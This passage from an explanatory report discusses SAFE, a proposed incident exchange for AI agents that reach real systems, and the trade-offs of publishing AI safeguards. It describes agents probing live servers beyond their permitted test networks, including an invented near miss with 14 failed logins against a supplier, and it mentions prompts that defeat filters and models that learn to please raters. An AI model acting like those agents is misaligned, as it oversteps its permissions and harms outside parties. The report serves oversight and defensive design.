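- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Whether an incident is reportable does not depend on the AI system's intent. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of a simulation has still caused a reportable incident.

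Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that these would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes anything when an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it. Other companies running similar agents would want to know about that behaviour before one of their own agents succeeds.

After an incident, the member would preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, the record of its actions, its permissions, the versions of the model and safeguards, and any human approvals. Much of this comes from the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and controls what it can reach. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison holds only if the harness keeps good records. An operator that logs very little may never notice a near miss, and would have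 little evidence to hand over if it did.

The deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report them, are:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
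| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", a large exception that a company expecting a lawsuit could probably use to stay silent for much longer. The deadline is achievable, since Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts in July within about a week of the discovery. But each was under pressure to publish because it knew that the other had evidence of what had happened. A company whose agent fails to get into anything does not face that pressure.

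*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems on seven points, including who receives the reports, whether anyone enforces reporting and what happens afterwards. SAFE is specific about what to report and when, but much less specific about enforcement. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn from failures without focusing on blame or enforcement, so it is unclear what would happen to a member that ignored a deadline.

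### How joint analysis could help

SAFE's analysts would examine the whole system around a failure: the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the people involved and the outside suppliers. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that a review would also consider whether a partner had undermined a control the member relied on. For example, a developer might believe its test network is isolated when a cloud provider has connected it to the internet.

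Pooling reports mainly helps analysts recognise problems that each company rarely sees. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mistake has a 2 percent chance of causing a near miss at any one company in a given year. A single company would see it about once in 50 years and might dismiss it as a one-off. Across 120 companies, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least two will see it in the same year. If companies report only a quarter of their near misses, the chance that SAFE receives at least two reports that year falls to about 12 percent. The exchange therefore depends heavily on members' willingness to report events that nobody else has noticed.

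### What the catalogue would contain

Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a "shared catalog of defensive recommendations" with five kinds of material. The examples in this table are illustrations for an agent that strays outside its test network:

| Material | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable test | Lets other developers check their own agents | Place a decoy server outside the permitted area and record whether the agent contacts it |
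| Machine-readable policy | Gives software rules that it can enforce directly | A file of the only addresses the agent may contact |
| Detection rule | Triggers an alert when a pattern appears | Warn staff when the agent tries an address that is not in the file |
| Reference configuration | Provides recommended settings for a system | Settings for a test network that blocks all outside connections |
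| Response guidance | Tells staff what to do after a failure | Stop the agent, save its records, replace its passwords and call the affected company |

Most of this would be far more detailed than an item in the MIT database. An engineer could load a policy file or run a test after adapting it to the company's harness.

The draft already suggests some measures for agents that reach real systems by accident. A developer could block outgoing connections by default, list the targets an agent may approach, have someone independent check that the test network is isolated, monitor the agent in real time, and stop it automatically when its permission is unclear. None of these ideas is new, and security engineers have blocked connections by default for decades. SAFE could add evidence about how often such measures fail with AI agents and why, which most existing catalogues lack.

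### A near miss, from report to entry

**The following case is invented.** A software company asks an AI agent to look for flaws in a copy of its payroll program. The agent works on a test network that should have no outside connections, but an engineer has opened one for software updates and forgotten to close it. The agent finds a supplier's live payroll server and tries to log in 14 times, failing each time. An employee notices an alert and immediately stops the agent.

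This is a near miss because the agent never gained access to anything and the employee stopped it as soon as anyone suspected a problem. If the employee had let it continue for an hour out of curiosity, the company would have had an incident to report, even if every login had failed.

The company saves the agent's records, calls the supplier the same day and sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It decides not to publish its own account, since the agent exposed no data. SAFE's analysts then find two earlier reports in which someone had opened a test network for updates. They write an entry about the shared cause and remove details that could identify the company or help an attacker:

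| Detail | Confidential report | Published entry |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Its name and a contact person | "A software company" |
| Target | The supplier's name and the server's address | "A supplier's live server" |
| Time | 14:12 on 6 October 2026 | "Late 2026" |
| Model | Name and version | Name and version |
| Agent's records | Every instruction and action | "The agent tried to log in 14 times" |
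| Passwords the agent held | A full list | Removed |
| Cause | The setting and the engineer's account of it | The setting |
| Remedy | What the company changed | The same changes, as instructions |

The entry keeps the model's name because other developers need it to judge whether the case applies to them. Thousands of companies use this model, so the name doesn't reveal which of them tested it. Naming an unreleased model would identify the tester, since only its developer could have been testing it.

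Removing names works less well for frontier developers than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies test the hacking skills of the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. SAFE could wait until it had several similar cases and describe them together, but this would delay the warning. According to TinyFish (2026), an AI company's newsletter, the draft lists removing identifying details as a principle, but the Alliance had not yet put it into practice as of August.

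The finished entry contains instructions for developers to block all outside connections, install updates from a copy inside the network, and check the isolation before every test. It also includes a reusable test with a decoy server. The agent reached the decoy in 9 of 20 trials before the change and in none of 20 afterwards. The true rate after the change could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. Showing that it is probably below 1 percent would take about 300 trials without a failure.

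The entry also lists the method's limits. The analysts tested one agent on one kind of network, and the method gives no protection if an employee gives the agent a password for a live system. The company could publish the remedy itself, but only the exchange could add that the same mistake had occurred at two other companies.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Frontier developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, under an agreement announced in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws that could undermine an AI system's safety or security, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. SAFE has no clear equivalent of the last category. Through the Forum, a developer could warn others that its newest model is unexpectedly good at planning a biological attack, even if nothing has gone wrong.

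In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary information sharing, which can be informal and continuous, from incident reporting, which involves formal notification. SAFE would combine the two, since companies would join voluntarily but then accept fixed deadlines.

Outsiders can see what the Forum's agreement covers and who belongs to the Forum, but little else. They can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether a warning led anyone to change a safeguard. The Forum publishes technical reports, including the one on mitigations, but readers can't know which advice came from a confidential exchange.

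Because the membership is small, a developer may be willing to show five competitors a prompt that defeats its filter, even though it would never put that prompt in a public catalogue. But a small company that builds a product on an open-weight model gets none of that help. SAFE would publish tests and settings that such a company could use without joining. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, so they could pass general lessons from one group to the other, though probably not other members' secrets.

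### The missing developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members of the Alliance when it proposed SAFE. Their absence is a serious gap because the incidents that prompted the proposal came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Stack reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company stayed out of concern that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and that he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

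SAFE would cover closed models as well as open ones, and a victim could report an incident even if the developer responsible was not a member. Hugging Face could have reported its incident this way in July. But a victim has only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its own systems, while OpenAI had the models' instructions and the test settings. Analysts would need both to work out which control had failed.

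The two absent companies can publish their findings in other ways, as they did in July. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. Other developers can learn from published accounts, but each company chooses which failures to describe, and an outside analyst can't compare those failures with the near misses the company left out.

### Why a company might stay silent

Companies that report to SAFE would have no special legal protection, unlike pilots who report to NASA. TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and warns that evidence a company preserves for SAFE could be used in a lawsuit against the company.

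Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This optimism has some basis, since security teams routinely exchange information about attackers. But a SAFE report may describe the company's own wrongdoing rather than an attacker's. Support for a draft is also weak evidence that a company will share a damaging report once its lawyers are reviewing it.

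Reports of near misses may be the hardest to obtain. In a comment on an article about SAFE, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without waiting for the pilot to report it. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its agents. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would give AI companies immunity after the failures of July.

### Who would control the findings

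CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* is by Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported to NASA that he had mistakenly flown into restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He trusted NASA partly because it was a public body with no commercial stake in the outcome. SAFE has no such body at its centre, and Accascina proposes that public institutions such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute lessons.

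He also objects to letting a company decide alone whether a finding is safe to publish, because it could pass off embarrassment as a security concern. He would instead keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow, open to review and temporary. In the payroll example, the company could ask SAFE to delay the entry until the supplier had checked its server, but could not block it permanently.

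Members' commercial interests are also a concern. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that train and run AI models, so it benefits when more companies run their own models. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA urges policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions. Red Hat, another of SAFE's drafters, signed a letter from Microsoft supporting open-weight models. Members with these interests might be quicker to publicise a case in which a closed model hampered defenders than one in which an attacker removed an open model's safeguards.

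The Linux Foundation responds that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings. NVIDIA's decision to hand over the Alliance makes control by one company less likely. A shared bias would be harder to prevent, because many members favour open models, while Anthropic, which has doubts about them, has not joined. Reviewers from outside the Alliance could help, especially if they could see the reports SAFE chose not to turn into entries.

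Someone also has to check the tools that members contribute. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, called the Alliance's approach "a little bit fraught", according to SiliconANGLE. He asked how anyone can validate open-source software that is built from contributions and managed in the open. He thought signing code might help, though open-source projects run largely on volunteers. Digital signatures can prove who published a detection rule and that nobody has altered it since, but the rule still has to be tested to find out whether it works.

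### Status and membership

SAFE was still a draft in September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance listed it on its website as the current request for comments. It is unclear whether the Alliance has since adopted a final version or begun accepting reports. As of early December, the catalogue is best treated as a plan, and there is no evidence yet about how many companies would contribute or whether its entries would prevent incidents.

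In late October, NVIDIA's list of about 120 partners still did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. NVIDIA had updated the list since the launch to add Amazon, which joined on 4 August. The list also included several other companies that train AI models, such as Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceXAI, so SAFE could receive some reports from developers even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never join.

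## When publishing a safeguard helps attackers

The maintainers of a catalogue like the one planned for SAFE would have to decide how much detail about each safeguard to publish. More detail helps more developers install a safeguard, but may also help attackers get past it. Researchers in philosophy, law and computer security have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly for other technologies.

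### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes many kinds of information hazard, the risks that come from spreading true information. Three matter most for a library:

- **Data hazard:** specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details. Simply learning that something is possible can help, because it shows that the effort is likely to pay off.
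- **Attention hazard:** the facts are already public, but someone points out which ones matter.

Attention hazards are awkward for a library because a good entry lists the safeguard's known limits. A developer needs that list to avoid over-relying on the safeguard, but an attacker can use it to decide where to start. Bostrom observes that defenders' conclusions become more useful to an enemy as the defenders get better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

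Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. The security engineer Ross Anderson gives an example in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. In February 2003, Citibank obtained a court order to stop him and two colleagues from reporting flaws in cash machine systems that had come up in a trial. They had published the attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times.

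Bostrom thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has dangers too. He also warns that people who control secrets gain status and power from them, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the need for secrecy. A company may also have a commercial reason. For example, a developer that withholds a filter "for security" may mainly want to keep it from competitors. The legal scholar Peter Swire treats security and competitive advantage as largely separate motives for disclosing or withholding information, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

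Bostrom's categories can help a library's editors notice a risk, but he does not try to measure how common or serious each hazard is. The editors still have to weigh the risk against the benefits of publishing.

### Public designs and secret keys

Cryptographers long ago accepted Auguste Kerckhoffs's 19th-century argument that a system for secret messages should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a secret value that users can easily replace. The design is much harder to replace because many people use the same one, so if security depends on keeping the design secret, a single leak could make the system fail for all of them.

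Cryptographers therefore usually publish a new design and invite others to break it before anyone relies on it. One example is HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers wanted it to resist future quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods now in use.

HAWK was a candidate in a public competition run by the US standards institute NIST. Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (December 2025) encouraged researchers on NIST's behalf to try to break the candidates. HAWK survived that round and is among the finalists NIST chose in May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

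The scheme's security depended on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew whether anyone could find it efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found one in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave it advice on managing the project.

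For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the security the designers had promised. That would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). Nobody had to replace any software, because no one had deployed HAWK.

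Because HAWK's design was public, outside researchers could build on one another's attempts to break it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Another researcher, Daan van Gent, believes that his own work with a colleague was missing only one modest step.

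The timing was just as important. If NIST had standardized HAWK before anyone found the flaw, publishing the attack would have helped criminals while companies were still replacing the software. Ducas also notes that a person reached similar results later that week. The discovery may have been due anyway, or knowing that an attack existed may have made it easier to find, which would be an example of Bostrom's idea hazard.

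AI safeguards don't divide into a public design and a secret key as neatly as cryptographic schemes do. Learning one HAWK user's key reveals nothing about another user's key. But if two companies train filters from the same recipe on similar data, the filters will probably make some of the same mistakes, and an attacker who studies one will learn something about the other. Developers should still assume, as Kerckhoffs advised, that attackers will eventually learn the design. That is a reason to build safeguards that work even after publication, but it doesn't show that publishing every existing safeguard is harmless.

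### When secrecy wears off

Military planners usually take the opposite view from cryptographers and keep their defences secret. Swire set out to explain why both can be right in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. His model asks how much disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

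| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone can already find | Open source: outside experts improve the system |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: warnings about an active threat |

Many AI safeguards belong in the bottom right, where both sides gain and the decision is hardest.

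Whether publishing a safeguard helps attackers depends largely on how often they can try. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a homeowner who digs a pit on the path to the house and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but others soon learn to walk around it. The homeowner can recover some of the advantage by digging several pits and moving them unpredictably between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without noticing it.

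Users can probe a filter that visibly blocks requests, as they can a web firewall, so its details gradually become less secret whether or not the developer publishes them. Monitoring that quietly refers conversations to a human reviewer gives users little feedback, so developers have more to gain from keeping its details secret.

They can also make repeated attempts more expensive, for example by closing the accounts of people who keep testing the limits. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP, summarizes Swire as arguing that secrecy makes more sense when probing a system is impossible, expensive or pointless.

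Swire also considers whether defenders can reach one another privately. An army can identify its own soldiers and order them to improve a defence, so it has little need to publish. Publication is more useful when many unknown people need the defence and nobody can order them to adopt it. A frontier developer could privately warn the few other companies that train comparable models, but could not identify every small company that runs a chatbot.

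### A theorem about open and closed systems

Anderson approached the same dispute mathematically. He proved that, under ideal conditions, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally.

His model concerns a large program with many flaws, which testers fix as they find them. After *t* hours of testing, the rate at which further flaws appear is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that secrecy makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. It slows attackers down by that factor, but it also slows the testers, who get only as much done as they would have in *t*/*λ* hours with full access. The rate at which attackers find flaws is therefore:

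(1/*λ*) × *K* / (*t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

If flaws become five times harder to find, for example, testers leave more of them in the program, but attackers take five times as long to find each one, so the two effects cancel.

Anderson wanted to draw attention to the conditions that upset this balance, such as unequal access. If the developer tests with full access and attackers have none, the rate falls to *K*/(*λt*), and secrecy helps. In ordinary commercial software this advantage soon fades, because tens of thousands of outside users do far more testing than the staff. It could last longer for a filter against biological weapons requests, since few outsiders have the expertise to test it properly.

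The theorem also assumes that someone fixes each flaw as soon as they find it. AI developers can often only make a failure less common. Attackers then keep some of the benefit of the discovery and gain the advantage.

### Why the habits of software security may not fit AI

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics used arguments from the same field. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that defenders needed to study such tools and that criminals could build their own anyway.

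Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that neither side should have assumed that the lessons of software security apply to AI. They propose comparing what publication does for attackers with what it does for defenders. The main factors are:

| Factor | Publication is safer if | Publication is riskier if |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' existing knowledge | They have the information or would soon discover it | They could not discover it themselves |
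| Attackers' ability to use it | They would need much more skill or money | The publication contains everything they need |
| Transferability | Knowing the defence does little to help an attack | Knowing the defence makes an attack easier |
| Defenders' existing knowledge | They would not have found it alone | They already know it |
| Work on a solution | Many more people will look for one | Few people will respond |
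| Availability of a solution | A small change removes the weakness | The weakness is part of how the system works |
| Cost of spreading a solution | One company can install it for everyone | Millions of people must each change something |

Software flaws usually do well on the last two factors, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

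Shevlane and Dafoe give reasons to think that AI often resembles the locks more than the software. AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Detecting the fake might also require software that listens to everyone's calls and sometimes raises false alarms.

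The defenders are also often large technology companies with their own AI researchers. They may be the most likely to discover the published idea themselves, which reduces the benefit of telling them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss AI research in general, and their main examples are tools that someone could misuse directly, such as text generators. A library would publish defences, so some of the factors they consider are more favourable to publishing. A company that runs its own chatbot can install a new filter for all its users at once, and a small company might never have invented the filter itself. The main remaining worry is transferability, because attackers adapt to safeguards they know about. This is one reason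 Shevlane and Dafoe advise against making detection systems freely available.

They also point out that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new insight mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and a finished model helps those who can't afford to train one. This applies to small developers as well as attackers, so the details that would most help a small company adopt a safeguard may also help a less skilled attacker study it.

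Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Otherwise each could use the others as an excuse, and all of them would publish something that none of them thought safe.

### A break-even calculation

None of these models gives a number. **The following model is the author's own illustration, and all its figures are invented.** It compares the harm a published safeguard prevents on new systems with the protection existing systems lose.

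Suppose attackers would cause 100 units of harm if no system had the safeguard. The model uses four quantities:

- *s* is the share of this harm that would pass through systems already using the safeguard.
- *a* is the share that would pass through systems that adopt it because of publication.
- *e* is the safeguard's effectiveness while secret, meaning the share of harm it prevents on a protected system.
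- *d* is the effectiveness it loses when attackers can read about it.

While the safeguard is secret, it prevents a share *se* of the total harm. After publication it protects more systems but works less well, so it prevents (*s* + *a*)(*e* − *d*). Publication reduces harm if the second figure is larger, which simplifies to:

*a*(*e* − *d*) > *sd*

The left side is the harm prevented on new systems, and the right side is the protection lost on old ones. The two are equal when *d* = *ae*/(*s* + *a*).

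Let *s* = 0.6, *a* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8, so the break-even loss of effectiveness is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2. Out of 100 units of potential harm, the safeguard prevents 48 while it is secret. If publication reduces its effectiveness by 0.1, it prevents 100 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 units. If the loss is 0.3, it prevents only 40.

The result depends heavily on who already has the safeguard. If *s* were 0.2 and *a* were 0.6, the break-even loss would rise to 0.6. Publishing a safeguard that only one small company uses is therefore more likely to be worthwhile than publishing one that nearly everyone has, provided that others will adopt it.

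So far the model assumes that attackers give up when a safeguard stops them. Some will try an unprotected system instead. The table shows how much harm remains under three assumptions, if every attempt that moves succeeds:

| What blocked attackers do | Safeguard secret | Published, *d* = 0.1 | Published, *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them move | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Half of them move | 76 | 72 | 80 |
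| The share who move equals the share of harm still unprotected | 71 | 55 | 68 |

When half the blocked attackers move, the break-even loss is still 0.2, but the decision matters less because the safeguard prevents half as much harm either way. The third row assumes that attackers find it harder to move as fewer unprotected systems remain. Publication cuts the unprotected share from 0.4 to 0.2, so fewer attackers move. The break-even loss rises to 0.35, and even the version with *d* = 0.3 does some good.

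In the extreme case, every blocked attacker moves to an unprotected system, so the safeguard prevents nothing unless everyone adopts it. This resembles Varian's weakest-link case. Universal adoption would then justify a large loss in the safeguard's effectiveness, but it is unlikely while people can remove safeguards from open-weight models. In practice, an attacker who moves may end up with a less capable system and do less harm.

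Secrecy may also lose its value over time, as Swire's pit does. Suppose that repeated probing would reduce the secret safeguard's effectiveness from 0.8 to 0.6 within a year, while publication would reduce it to 0.5. At the end of the year, if no attackers move, the secret version would prevent 36 units of harm and the published one 40, so publication would be the better choice. A fair estimate of *d* should count only the loss that publication adds, which is 0.1 of the total 0.3.

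Publication can also improve a safeguard if outsiders find flaws that its developer then fixes. The calculation leaves this out, so it underestimates the benefit of publishing safeguards that many competent people would examine. HAWK's reviewers had a strong professional interest in breaking it, but an obscure filter might get attention only from attackers.

### Which parts of an entry to publish

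Developers rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The break-even test applies separately to each part of an entry. The following ratings are judgements for a typical input filter, since nobody has measured *a* or *d* for real ones:

| Part | Help to new adopters | Likely loss of effectiveness | Suitable readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Small on their own | Close to none | Everyone |
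| Code | Large | Small if adopters train their own filters | Usually everyone |
| Exact thresholds | Very small | Moderate | The developer's own staff and testers |
| Test sets | Large | Moderate | Everyone for one part, independent testers for the rest |
| Examples of harmful requests | Large | High | Approved developers |

General principles are safe to publish because attackers can already assume that a large chatbot has filters. For example, an entry could advise developers to add permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones to a filter's training data. This would help developers avoid annoying customers by wrongly blocking their requests, but an attacker would learn almost nothing about a particular filter.

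Publishing code usually offers the most benefit for the risk, because it can save an adopter weeks of work and most of it handles routine jobs such as loading data and measuring errors. The risk rises if many companies use the same trained filter, since an attacker could practise on a private copy. Each company can reduce that risk by training its own version on different examples, although similar filters may still share weaknesses.

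The exact threshold at which a filter blocks a request has little value to other companies, because their chatbots and customers will need different ones. If publishing it would extend protection to systems carrying only another 1 percent of the harm, and the other figures stay the same, the break-even loss is about 0.013, so even a slight benefit to attackers would outweigh the gain. The library could instead explain how to choose a threshold, and the company could change its own from time to time so that attackers who learn it can't rely on it for long.

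Examples of harmful requests are the hardest case. Developers need realistic examples to train and test a filter, and small companies may not have the experts to write them. But some examples are data hazards, because the request itself contains dangerous knowledge or shows which questions a person planning an attack should ask. These examples could cause harm even if no filter existed, and the calculation does not include that harm. Tiered access suits this material better than publishing or withholding all of it.

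### When models train on the test

A published test can also stop working without any help from attackers. Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test's questions and correct responses. A model trained on them may score higher on the test without behaving any better in real conversations, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

Suppose a chatbot normally refuses 70 percent of harmful requests and is tested on 1,000 of them. If 300 were in its training data and it has learned to refuse all of those, it will refuse 300 plus 70 percent of the other 700, or 790. It scores 79 percent but still refuses only 70 percent of requests it has never seen. Someone comparing scores would wrongly choose it over a chatbot that scored 75 percent without having seen any of the test requests.

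Developers can train a model on a published test by accident. A developer may not know that a website has copied the test, and a translated or reworded version is hard to find by searching for the original text. Some researchers put a unique string of characters in every file of a test so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training data. This works only if developers cooperate and nobody removes the string when copying the questions.

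A library can protect its measurements better by publishing only part of each test while an independent tester keeps the rest private. Outsiders can then see what kind of requests the test contains and check that the scoring is sensible. A chatbot that does much better on the public part may have been trained on it. The tester should write the whole test first and divide it at random, because otherwise one part might be easier.

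Even the private part of a test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who submits 50 versions of a filter and keeps the one with the best score has started to fit the filter to the test without seeing any of the questions. The tester could limit the number of attempts and replace some questions each year. Publishing the method for writing new questions would be safer than publishing all the questions, and would let other groups build their own tests.

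### Safety methods that also make models more capable

Publication can also increase risk by making AI systems more powerful in general, an effect separate from *d*. In the example with *d* = 0.1, publication reduces harm from 52 units to 44. If the published method also made AI models more useful to attackers, and this raised harm by about 18 percent everywhere, the increase would cancel the gain.

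The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people choose the better of two answers from a language model. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method because many goals, such as being helpful without being rude, are easier to recognise than to write down as rules.

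RLHF also made language models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year it released ChatGPT, trained with the same general method.

Critics argue that RLHF, published as safety research, turned unreliable text generators into popular products. They say this attracted money and competition, which sped up the development of more dangerous systems. Some add that RLHF can teach a model to please the people rating it without making it trustworthy.

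Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has defended the research, arguing that companies would soon have adopted something similar anyway and that avoiding it would mostly have delayed progress, which would then have come more suddenly. Supporters can also point out that researchers needed a basic method for training models to follow instructions before they could study its failures and develop better methods.

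The disagreement depends largely on how long the delay would have been, which we can't know. A delay of a few months would have done little for safety, while a delay of several years might have given researchers time to find better methods. Christiano's first argument also takes other people's behaviour as fixed, which makes it close to the one that Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to set aside. However, it is more convincing for a simple idea that many companies had a strong commercial reason to try than for one that only a few specialists could have discovered.

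A library can't settle this dispute, but it could ask contributors to test a model's general abilities before and after applying a technique. A filter should barely change them. If a new training method greatly improves a model's programming or planning, the editors should consider a narrower release. Such a test would still miss indirect effects. RLHF mattered partly because it made models pleasant to use, and a test of programming skill might not have shown how much investment that would attract.

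### Sorting practices by risk

A proposal from early 2024 would sort the practices of AI companies by how risky it is to collaborate on them. It recommends publishing low-risk practices openly and sharing the riskier ones directly between companies or through an industry body. It rates nine practices:

| Practice | Potential safety improvement | Potential downside |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Moderate | Low |
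| Red teaming | High | Low |
| Third-party audits | Low | Low |
| Separating duties so that no one person can release a model | Moderate | Low |
| Background checks | Low | Low |
| Information security | High | Low |
| Incident reporting | Moderate | High |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | High | High |
| Alignment techniques | High | High |

The ratings are high mainly because information about a model's abilities could help competitors build more powerful models. For example, a company that reports an incident might reveal that its model can do something nobody expected. Alignment techniques are rated high because, as with RLHF, it is hard to separate safety from capability.

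The ratings are one person's subjective judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. The proposal's text puts incident reporting among the low-risk practices and cybersecurity among the riskier ones, but its table reverses them. Both versions are defensible because each category includes both safe and risky material. General advice on protecting a model from theft is safe to publish, while a description of one company's defences is not. An incident report may contain a simple lesson about a network setting, or it may reveal a dangerous ability.

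The ratings would therefore be more useful if they applied to individual parts of a practice. Red teaming has a low rating, which is appropriate for a guide to recruiting testers and recording their results. But a red team may also produce a list of requests that got dangerous answers from a chatbot, which is among the most sensitive material a library could hold. An editor who relied on the rating for red teaming as a whole could publish the list along with the guide.

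## Why competitors share or hold back, and what antitrust law allows

Even if a technique is safe to publish, its developer may prefer to keep it private. Publishing takes work and can help competitors. Lawyers also sometimes advise against it, in some cases because antitrust law limits how far competitors may cooperate.

### What a developer gains and loses

Publishing a technique can improve a company's reputation with customers, regulators and the researchers it wants to hire. It can also prevent an accident elsewhere that would hurt the whole industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to share operating experience, partly because another accident at any company's plant could have turned the public against all of them.

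Outsiders may improve a published technique for free, as when users of open safety models report problems to ROOST. A company that publishes early can also influence industry standards. If regulators adopt its test, the company already knows how to pass, while competitors may have to change their systems.

Companies may hold back because writing an entry takes work and may reveal trade secrets. A company that advertises its model as the safest would lose a selling point if competitors could copy what makes it safe. Publishing can also create legal risk. If a company describes a filter and then releases a product without it, an injured customer could use the entry to argue that the company knew how to prevent the harm.

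These costs matter more when companies are racing to release products. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition between language model developers "pretty ferocious" in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited their almost weekly releases as a sign of health.

Competitors cooperate more readily when a threat affects their own products. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant, but not with unlawful collaboration* (2026) mentions an April report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Each had an obvious commercial reason to take part. A developer has a weaker reason to share a technique that mainly protects other companies' customers.

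### When each developer waits for the others

Suppose developers A and B have each invented the same safeguard, which many smaller companies lack. If either publishes it, the smaller companies will avoid accidents that would have cost A and B $5 million each in lost business. Publishing costs $3 million. **These figures are invented.** The table shows each developer's gain in millions of dollars:

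| | B publishes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A gains 2, B gains 5 |
| **A waits** | A gains 5, B gains 2 | Neither gains anything |

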